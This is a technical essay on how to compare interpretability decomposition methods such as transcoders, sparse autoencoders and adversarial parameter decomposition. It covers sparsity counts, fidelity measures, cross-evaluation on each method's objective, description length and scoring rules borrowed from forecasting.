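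A transcoder latent spans at least one whole MLP, from the residual stream to the MLP's output. A subcomponent spans only half of one MLP, either from the residual stream to the neurons or from the neurons to the output.

Braun and colleagues point out that a latent counts as active whatever happens to its contribution later on, whereas a subcomponent counts only if the model's output depends on it. A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input but not count if later computation suppresses its effect. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues measure this response separately, and they expect more subcomponents to respond than to affect the output. An L0 based on causal importance should therefore be lower than one based on responses.

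### Three ways to count

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their small language model at once and counted the active parts in three ways:

1. Active parts per module, where a module is one encoder in a transcoder or one weight matrix in a parameter decomposition.
2. Active parts per reconstructed MLP output. This count allows for the two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several outputs.
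3. Total active parameters, meaning all the weights in the active parts.

The number of weights in a part depends on the shapes of the matrices. In this model the residual stream has 768 entries and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A per-layer latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 768 weights each, for a total of 1,536. *Weights Read and Write Features* treats a latent as a rank-one piece made of these two directions, which supports counting latents and subcomponents in the same way. An MLP subcomponent has one vector of 768 weights and one of 3,072, for a total of 3,840. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840 weights, because it has one encoder direction and four decoder directions. A cross-layer latent in the last layer has 1,536, because it can write to only one output.

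The table applies the three counts to 20 active parts per module. The figures are illustrative, calculated from the matrix shapes rather than taken from the paper's results, and they leave out biases.

| | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active parts per MLP output | 20 | 50 on average | 40 |
| Total active parameters, four MLPs | 122,880 | 215,040 | 614,400 |

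The cross-layer average is 50 because the first MLP's output draws on 20 latents and the fourth's draws on 80. The per-layer transcoder and the parameter decomposition are tied in the first row, differ by a factor of two in the second, and differ by a factor of five in the third. Bushnaq and colleagues found parameter decomposition ahead under all three ways of counting, so their ranking did not depend on which one they chose.

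None of the counts includes the network that assigns the causal importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 539 million weights, eight times as many as the model being explained. One reason to leave it out is that it only selects subcomponents, and the model's own weights then compute the output. But a transcoder's encoder also selects latents, and the count of active parameters includes the encoder directions of active latents.

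L0 also depends on how much of the model it covers. This decomposition's L0 of 205 is a total over 24 matrices, including those in the attention layers. That averages about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix, but the second layer uses about 3 per matrix and the last layer about 15.

### Four scales for fidelity

Activation error is the easiest measure of fidelity to compute, but the same error can harm a model's predictions more in some places than in others. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs throughout the Gemma 2 language models. The SAEs left roughly the same share of variance unexplained in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but those for the residual stream consistently increased cross-entropy more. They suggest that this is because one MLP's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error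 in it changes little of what later layers receive.

How much loss recovered flatters a method depends on how bad its zero point is. In the online version of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, Goodfire, the company that led the work, gives a figure for setting all the decomposed weight matrices to zero: a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 67.2 from the original model. A model that ignored the text and gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx 10.8$. On a scale where 67.2 counts as 0 per cent recovered, this useless model would score at least

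$$1-\frac{10.8}{67.2}\approx 84\%$$

Cross-entropy degradation needs no such zero point, but it is hard to say whether an increase of 0.2 is large. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed converting the loss into pretraining compute. One finds the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the model with the decomposition in place, and reports the share of the total training compute used by then. Bushnaq and colleagues give these figures for their decomposition:

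| Subcomponents in use | Cross-entropy | Increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| All, with random reductions | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss of 0.01 is equivalent to losing the last 17.6 per cent of training. An increase of 0.23 lowers the typical probability given to the correct next token by about a fifth, and returns the model to a point less than an eighth of the way through training. Small increases in loss look large on the compute scale because loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end.

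The table also shows that fidelity and sparsity figures have to come from the same setting. The L0 of 205 goes with a fidelity of 11.8 per cent, because the 82.4 per cent figure uses every subcomponent.

The figure of 11.8 per cent for compute recovered may be too high, because the original model's learning rate was still high when an eighth of its training was complete. A shorter run designed to end there would probably have reached a lower loss. Compute recovered also depends on the model, since a given increase in loss lowers it more when the model's loss curve is flatter at the end of training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results for a whole model, 8 to 27 per cent, with the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported after replacing activations at one layer of GPT-4. They caution that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

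### Matching the budgets

Dictionary size affects both fidelity and sparsity. A larger dictionary has more directions to choose from, so it can reach a lower error with the same number of active latents. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call comparing errors across dictionary sizes "not a fair comparison."

The stated size can be misleading, since some parts never activate. Gao and colleagues cite another team's SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Researchers also define "alive" differently. Of the 38,912 subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million, but only about 6,500 to 7,000 activated at least once per million tokens. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead only after it goes 10 million tokens without activating.

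In the comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues, the decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 sequences of 512 tokens), while each transcoder trained on 500 million. Each step of the decomposition also took more compute, because it included a search for damaging reductions and a pass through the large importance network. The gap in data matters only if the transcoders were still improving when their training stopped. This is more likely for larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-2 Small grows roughly as the 0.6th power of its size. At that rate, a dictionary of 32,000 latents needs about 3.5 times as much data as one of 4,000, yet both sizes of transcoder received the same amount. Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with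 a million.

Tuning effort is harder to measure. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that they usually need to adjust when they decompose a new model, three of which take extensive tuning. They trained all their transcoders at the same learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate for an SAE falls with the square root of dictionary size, so a single rate may have suited one size of transcoder better than the other. A fair comparison would report how many settings the researchers tried for each method.

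Even with equal budgets, researchers have to compare whole curves of error against L0. Lieberum and colleagues traced each curve by fixing the dictionary size and varying the sparsity penalty. When a method cannot reach an exact L0, researchers can estimate its error at that L0 from neighbouring points, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Matching at the wrong L0

Comparing whole curves still assumes that lower error at the same L0 is better. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this assumption fails when L0 is too low. The experiment used synthetic activations built from 50 orthogonal features, some of which tended to occur together, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly.

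Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE whose directions they had set to the true features, with the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. It had too few active latents to represent every feature present, and it lowered its error by mixing features. A latent that mainly represents one feature can include some of another that often occurs with it, and so roughly reconstruct both. If the two features rarely occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the other feature. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a little negative Harry Potter.

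Poor initialization does not explain the result. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution, with its L0 set to 1.8, moved away from that solution during training. The paper also proves that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error.

With only five active latents, the correct SAE could not represent eleven features separately. This case matters in practice because researchers don't know the true L0 of a language model, and a standard plot of error against L0 includes settings that are too low. If they compare two methods at an L0 of 5 when the true value is 11, both dictionaries will contain mixtures of features, and the one with the lower error may only have the better mixtures. The result is weak evidence about which method would find the true features at an L0 of 11.

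Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 in real models by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, which raises this average. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The best L0 may therefore differ between methods, and if it does, comparing them at the same L0 favours one of them. The two designs behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept.

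Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the similarity measure better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. At another layer of the same model, the average barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. At an L0 of 750, their results suggested that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. They studied SAEs, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to transcoders. If it does extend to them, Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders, which had between 8 and 64 active latents per layer, may have been too sparse to learn the right features.

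### Description length as a single currency

L0, dictionary size and precision could all be expressed in one unit, the bit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to somebody who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to say which of the $D$ latents it is and how strong it is. With $B$ bits for the strength, the description length is at most about

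$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

An SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though this comparison slightly favours the SAE because it explains only 93 per cent of the variance. Making the dictionary 32 times as large would add 5 bits per active latent, so L0 would have to fall from 65 to below 53 for the description to become shorter.

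Ranking SAEs by description length can reverse their ranking by L0. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of each other. One SAE has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Reconstruction is equally good, but the three-latent SAE has the lower L0, 0.19 against 0.20. If the sender encodes separately whether each latent is active, using the shortest code for its frequency, the two latents take 0.94 bits per input and the three take 0.95. If A and B instead occur together on 9 per cent of inputs, the three-latent SAE still has the lower L0, but it now also has the shorter description, at 0.60 bits per input against 0.94.

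Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, and denser SAEs had latents that looked like small fragments.

The method requires the SAEs to have nearly equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this makes it unsuitable for choosing an L0 at a fixed dictionary size, because changing L0 also changes the error. The researcher must also choose how much error to tolerate, how precisely to record each latent's strength, and which code to use. For example, since every bird is an animal, a code can include information about the "bird" latent only when the "animal" latent is active. With this code, a dictionary with a general animal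 latent can take fewer bits than one with separate latents for birds and other animals, despite its higher L0.

For different kinds of parts, the result also depends on what the receiver already has. Bushnaq and colleagues face this choice when they group subcomponents into larger components. If the receiver has the full list of $k$ components, naming an active one takes $\log_2 k$ bits. If the receiver has only the description of a single input, the sender must transmit the component's weights as well, at a cost proportional to its rank $r_i$. Their formula combines the two:

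$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of times component $i$ is active. The researcher sets $\alpha$, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully.

Whether the sender and receiver share a dictionary would also affect a comparison with transcoders. Specifying an active latent takes 19 bits, 12 to identify it among 4,096 latents and 7 to give its strength. Identifying one of the 3,072 subcomponents in an MLP's first matrix takes about 12 bits, and a list of the weights in use needs no strengths. With a shared dictionary, the subcomponent therefore takes fewer bits. Without one, the sender also has to transmit 3,840 weights for the subcomponent, compared with 1,536 for the latent. The latent's description specifies activations, whereas the subcomponent's specifies which weights the model needs.

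These bits also don't measure the work of understanding how parts combine. Ayonrinde and colleagues require that one can understand each active part separately and add up the explanations. An SAE's linear decoder allows this, but the outputs of subcomponents in an MLP's first matrix add together before the neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the joint effect of two subcomponents can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for that of the computation, and say that finding a general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity remains an open problem.

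## Scoring each method on the other's objective

Comparing methods on one method's training objective favours that method, and there is no neutral objective to use instead. In cross-evaluation, researchers therefore score each finished decomposition on every method's objective and consider the scores together.

### Filling in the table

1. List each method's objective and separate its fidelity term from its sparsity term. The weight between the two terms is the researcher's choice, so their sum is not comparable across methods.
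2. Make each fidelity term computable for every method. For example, to score a locally trained SAE on output divergence, researchers insert its reconstruction into the model and run the remaining layers.
3. Train each method at several sparsity settings, and compare fidelity at equal L0. Sparsity surrogates can have columns of their own.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), for instance, trained three seeds of each sparse coder and reported the mean with its standard error.
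5. Enter the scores on held-out data in a table with methods as rows and objectives as columns.

The table below uses invented numbers to show three possible patterns. Method A trains on squared error and method B on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's output. Both have the same L0, and lower scores are better.

| Pattern | Method | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
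| A wins both columns | A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Each wins its own | A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A loses narrowly and wins widely | A | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | B | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If A scores better on both objectives, it ranks higher whichever one the reader prefers. If the two methods also share an architecture and a sparsity measure, B could have had A's weights, so its training missed a better solution to its own objective. More tuning of B might then change the result.

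If each method scores best on the objective it was trained on, the table does not establish which method is better overall. Training would tend to produce this pattern even if both methods were equally good at finding the network's real parts. Choosing between them requires a separate reason to trust one objective more than the other.

In the last pattern, A nearly matches B on B's training objective, while B does badly on A's. Apparently many different decompositions can reach a KL divergence of about 0.10, and B's objective does little to determine which one training finds. This favours A, but not conclusively, because the network may never use the extra detail that A reconstructs.

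Readers can't tell directly from the scores whether a method lost narrowly, because the columns have different units. They can compare the gap with the variation between seeds, or estimate how many more active parts the losing method would need to match the other's score.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that KL divergence and reconstruction error can rank methods differently in real models. It compared transcoders with an MLP's own neurons after most of them had been pruned. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining neurons had a high KL divergence and reconstructed the MLP's output worse than guessing its mean would. Adding a trained linear map after them brought their KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but their reconstruction error remained much higher. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This conclusion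 treats KL divergence as more important than reconstruction error, which the table alone cannot justify.

*Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (Im, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller example from image generation. It compares three designs of generative adversarial network, which learns to make images by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Each design has its own training criterion, and Im, Ma and colleagues scored every design on all three criteria. For each score, they trained a new judging network from scratch and applied it to test images. The results below are for handwritten digits, averaged over ten seeds, with standard deviations for two of the criteria. Lower scores are better.

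| Design | Original criterion | Least-squares criterion | Wasserstein criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.0022 | −0.12 ± 0.013 | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
| Least-squares | −0.0030 | −0.13 ± 0.022 | 4.50 ± 1.94 |
| Wasserstein | −0.0004 | −0.05 ± 0.008 | 7.71 ± 1.89 |

The least-squares design has the best average in every column, and the Wasserstein design comes last on its own criterion. But the Wasserstein scores varied a lot between seeds, and Im and colleagues found significant differences between designs only on the least-squares criterion. The Wasserstein design's last place on its own criterion might therefore be due to chance, which a single seed could not have shown. The best design also depended on the data. On photographs of bedrooms, the Wasserstein design scored best on both criteria.

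### Retraining on the other objective

A decomposition method combines an architecture with a loss. If method A scores badly on B's objective, its architecture may be unable to do better, or it may score badly only because it wasn't trained on that objective. Training each architecture on each objective is a stronger design, and requires four sets of trained decompositions for two methods.

Suppose method A is trained on squared error and method B on KL divergence, and each scores better on its own objective. A's KL divergence is 0.25 and B's is 0.10. If A's architecture reaches 0.12 when trained on KL divergence, then 0.13 of the 0.15 gap came from the loss and 0.02 from the architecture. Training B's architecture on squared error gives a second estimate of this split. The two estimates can differ, since an architecture may suit one loss better than another.

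This design can change the conclusion. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives of parameter decomposition and transcoders, parameter decomposition no longer had a Pareto lead.

Retraining can also make the comparison unfair, because learning rates and other settings chosen for one loss may be poor for another. Each new combination needs its own tuning, or the swapped versions will look worse than they should.

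### When an objective is undefined for a rival

Some objectives refer to things that the other method doesn't have. For example, the loss in parameter decomposition includes the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, so its latents do not have to sum to any of the original matrices.

In such cases researchers can often still compare the terms that both methods share. They can measure the squared error of the output of an MLP with reduced weights, just as they would for a transcoder. They can also insert a transcoder into a model and measure the KL divergence of its output distribution from the original model's.

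Another option is to translate one method into the terms of the other. *Weights Read and Write Features* rewrites a transcoder, without its biases, as a parameter decomposition in which each latent is a rank-one component. The product of the encoder direction and the input is both the component's activation and its causal importance, and the component is used when this product is positive.

The translation makes it possible to compute an importance penalty for transcoders, but it changes what importance means, because a translated latent can have high importance even if later layers cancel its effect. A low score in this column would therefore mean something different for the transcoder than for the parameter decomposition.

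A translation can also introduce a choice that affects the result. Researchers often judge a generative model by the probability it assigns to test data. Adversarial networks do not provide this probability, but researchers can estimate it by assuming that each image comes with a certain amount of random noise. Im and colleagues tried three noise levels on the same network and got substantially different curves. When a translation depends on such a setting, researchers should report the score for several values. If no translation preserves the meaning of an objective, it is better to leave the cell empty than to give the other method the worst possible score.

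### End-to-end against local SAEs

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with the same architecture but different losses. They argued that squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what the network uses. An SAE could then use much of its dictionary for patterns in the data that hardly affect the model's predictions.

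The standard "local" SAE trains on the squared error in reconstructing the activation $\mathbf{a}^{(\ell)}$ at its own layer $\ell$, plus an L1 penalty. The end-to-end SAE keeps the penalty but drops the reconstruction term. Its output $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(\ell)}$ passes through the rest of the frozen model, and training minimizes the KL divergence between the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ and the original prediction $y$:

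$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\text{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this. The SAE could produce the right prediction by a route that the original model does not take, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore added a "downstream" variant, which also has to keep the activations at later layers close to the originals. With $L$ layers in the model,

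$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}+\frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{a}^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 6. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the team varied $\lambda$ to trace a curve for each loss. For closer study they picked three SAEs that increased the model's cross-entropy by similar amounts:

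| SAE | L0 | Latents alive | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE for the same increase in cross-entropy. At equal L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions increased cross-entropy by less than 45 per cent as much as the local SAE did. The advantage looks smaller at layer 10, where an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 62.3 increased cross-entropy by 0.131, compared with 0.202 for a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9.

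The comparison was otherwise fair to the local SAEs. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings to give the local SAE the best curve they could, then reused them for the other two. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, so they also tried giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data, but neither noticeably improved its curve.

However, the main measure, cross-entropy increase, was very close to the KL divergence that the winner trained on, and the local SAE trained on neither. Braun and colleagues considered whether this was a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argued that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimize for this directly. This argument supports giving the output column more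 weight, but a win in that column still isn't independent evidence that the latents are the network's real features.

The ranking reversed on activation reconstruction, where the end-to-end SAE had much higher error than the local one, both at layer 6 and at every later layer. Part of this error arose because the end-to-end SAE's outputs were too short. At positions after the first token, its output at layer 6 had on average only 31 per cent of the length of the original activation, compared with 92 per cent for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream at the input to each layer, so an output that is too short can still lead to nearly the right prediction. Correcting for length greatly reduced the error, but the end-to-end SAE still got the directions wrong more often than the local one.

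This part of the comparison favoured the local SAE, because the three SAEs were matched on cross-entropy but not on L0. The local SAE used an average of 69.4 active latents for reconstruction, while the end-to-end SAE used 27.5. A full cross-evaluation would also compare reconstruction at equal L0. Even so, the results resemble the pattern in which each method scores best on its own training objective.

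The downstream variant came closer to doing well on both objectives. It kept most of the gain in cross-entropy, and its reconstruction error was almost the same as the local SAE's at later layers, though still higher at layer 6, where its loss has no reconstruction term. This result is useful but expected, since the variant trains on both kinds of objective.

Properties that none of the losses targets provide stronger evidence. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different latents, while the local and downstream SAEs were consistent across seeds. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same predictions, which supports the worry about alternative routes. In automated interpretability tests, the downstream and local SAEs did equally well at similar L0. At similar cross-entropy, the downstream latents were easier to interpret than the local ones at layers 2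 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

Braun and colleagues also found an example of the waste they had suspected. One cluster of latents at layer 10 contained 593 from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream one. These latents had no obvious common theme, but all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. The local SAE reconstructed this direction faithfully, although the direction had little effect on the model's output.

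*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used another check on internal computation. It trained transcoders that make a base model behave like a reasoning model, then used them to replace only some of the layers at a time. The KL divergence was always lower than when transcoders replaced all the layers. If the transcoders had been compensating for each other's errors, using only some of them could have made the output worse.

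### How much of the gap a short finetune removes

The end-to-end results do not show whether local SAEs learn the wrong latents or nearly the right ones. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on squared error and switching to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained on the mixture throughout with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

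An adjustment of only rank 2 to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the improvement. Karvonen also tried adding small corrective layers after the SAE, which helped on their own but added little if the SAE had already been finetuned. These results suggest that much of the local SAE's deficit comes from a simple, shared source of error, and that the cross-entropy column makes its dictionary look worse than it is.

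With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better, even on cross-entropy. This is evidence about how well the training worked, not about which objective is better, as in the invented case where B scores worse than A on B's own objective. Karvonen suggests that squared error may be easier to optimize.

Finetuning on both KL divergence and squared error gave much better reconstruction than finetuning on KL divergence alone, and barely changed the loss on held-out text.

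The fully end-to-end SAEs also did worse on several of SAEBench's practical tests despite similar cross-entropy, so they probably learned different latents. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it can't shuffle tokens from different texts together, or that the latents may be truer to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests.

### Fixing the score in advance

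Forecasters face a similar problem, for which the theory is well developed. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three forecasters predicting the next day's value of a volatile asset. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always forecasts the true mean. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average scores over 100,000 forecasts, where relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast. The last row shows the scores of a statistician who gives the best forecast for each score separately.

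| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, adjusting to each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician, who always forecasts the mean, knows far more than the pessimist or the optimist but loses to the pessimist on absolute error and to the optimist on relative error. This happens because the best way to summarize the same knowledge depends on the score. Suppose the outcomes 0, 0 and 9 are equally likely. Forecasting the mean, 3, gives an average squared error of 18, compared with 27 for the median, 0. But the median has the lower average absolute error, 3 compared with 4 for the mean.

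Gneiting calls a score $S$ consistent for a target $T$, such as the mean, if reporting the target always minimizes the expected score. For any probability distribution $F$ of the outcome $Y$, and any other forecast $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(T(F),Y)\le\mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y)$$

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting concludes that a contest should either announce its score in advance, or name the target and use a score consistent for it. If a contest uses several scores with different targets, participants should be free to submit a different forecast for each.

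*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) applies the same idea to predicting where people look in an image. It shows that no single map of predicted attention can do well on all the usual metrics. Deriving a separate map for each metric from the same underlying model made the rankings agree. For decompositions, the nearest equivalents are to retrain each method on each objective or, with less compute, to keep the dictionary and finetune or re-encode it for each objective.

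### Dominance across a family of scores

Naming the target does not always settle the ranking, because many scores are consistent for the same target. For the mean, each of them comes from a convex function $\phi$. The score is the height of $\phi$ at the outcome $y$ above the tangent line that touches $\phi$ at the forecast $x$:

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\big[\phi(x)+(y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big]$$

Choosing $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. Scores from different choices of $\phi$ can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) says that one forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every consistent score.

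Checking infinitely many scores one by one would be impossible, but Ehm and colleagues proved that each is a weighted mixture of simple ones. For the mean, the simple score with threshold $\theta$ is

$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score measures what an investor loses by relying on the forecast. If an investment costs 5, the forecast return is 6 and the actual return is 2, the investor buys and loses 3. If the forecast had been 4, the investor would have stayed out and lost nothing. Plotting the average score against $\theta$ gives a curve for each forecaster. One forecaster dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. If the curves cross, neither dominates.

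Dominance is a demanding standard. In an example with ten forecasters and 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found that one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. They therefore agree with the economist Patton, who had recommended that whoever uses the forecasts should name one specific score. The equivalent for decompositions would be to state what a decomposition is for and choose a measure that fits that purpose before training anything.

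The analogy with forecasting is limited. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but they can't observe the true parts of a language model, so every column in a cross-evaluation table is a substitute for the comparison they would like to make. Winning every column is also much weaker than dominance in forecasting, because Ehm and colleagues' curves cover every score that is consistent for the target, whereas a cross-evaluation covers only the objectives that the methods were trained on.

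The real parts of a network are not guaranteed to get the best score either. When L0 was too low in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the correct dictionary had a higher squared error than a dictionary of mixed features. In forecasting terms, squared error at that L0 is not a consistent score for the correct dictionary. Gneiting proves that some targets have no consistent score, including conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of financial risk. Whether the real parts of a network have one is not yet a well-posed question, because researchers have not agreed on how to define those parts.

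## Parameter decomposition against transcoders

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with transcoders twice. When they trained each method on its usual objective, parameter decomposition was more faithful at every level of sparsity. When they trained both on the model's output, parameter decomposition lost that lead, but it stayed stable whenever the test differed from the training, while the transcoders did very badly. The value of this stability depends on how the method is trained.

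### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends the stochastic version from 2025. For each weight matrix, it adds a remainder $\Delta$ to the sum of subcomponents:

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

The remainder keeps the sum exact throughout training. Its causal importance is zero by definition, so the model should work without it.

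A separate eight-layer transformer assigns the causal importances $g_c$. It receives the activations that enter all the decomposed matrices, and it reads the text in both directions, so the importances at one token can depend on later tokens. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a number from 0 to 1, so the mask lies between $g_c$ and 1, as in the stochastic version.

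VPD chooses the values of $r_c$ in two ways. For random masks, it draws the values uniformly and applies the masks to a random selection of the weight matrices. For adversarial masks, a second optimizer adjusts the values to make the output as different from the original as possible. It makes three adjustments per training step and carries its values over to the next batch.

Random masks alone can miss rare, harmful combinations. Suppose the output goes wrong only when five particular subcomponents are within 0.1 of full strength and five others are within 0.1 of zero. About one random draw in ten billion would hit this combination, but an adversarial optimizer that follows the gradient might find it quickly. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they could find masks under which the model did worse than random.

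But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add an error of 0.01 to an output, half of them positive and half negative. The errors cancel, but an adversary that removes only the circuits with negative errors leaves an error of 0.5 by exploiting harmless noise on one input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch when they evaluate VPD, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

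The loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | The same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of $\lvert g_c\rvert^p$ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
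| Remainder size | The mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training because the penalty is easier to optimize when $p$ is large and closer to a count of nonzero values when $p$ is small.

The frequency term is there because one rank-one piece can sometimes carry out two unrelated computations. A subcomponent with importance 1 on $s$ tokens of a batch, and 0 on the rest, adds an amount proportional to

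$$s\log_2(1+s)$$

For one subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens, this is about 9,967. Two subcomponents that are important on 500 tokens each add a total of about 8,969, while the importance term is the same in both cases. The frequency term therefore makes the loss lower when the two computations are separated.

### The first comparison

The comparison used the same 67-million-parameter language model, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Transcoders replace only MLPs, so the comparison covered the model's four MLPs and left out the attention matrices that VPD also decomposed.

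Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with BatchTopK to minimize the squared error at each layer. They used dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents and allowed 8, 16, 32 or 64 active latents. At equal sparsity, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did under all three ways of counting active parts.

VPD trains on something close to cross-entropy, which gave it an advantage. But it did not train on the exact test condition, which keeps the subcomponents judged important at full strength and removes all others. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding this condition to the loss would make near-perfect reconstruction under it trivial, but would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the computation. They treat the score as informative for VPD only because VPD doesn't optimize it directly. By the same reasoning, a good score is weaker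 evidence for a transcoder that does optimize it directly, as in the second comparison.

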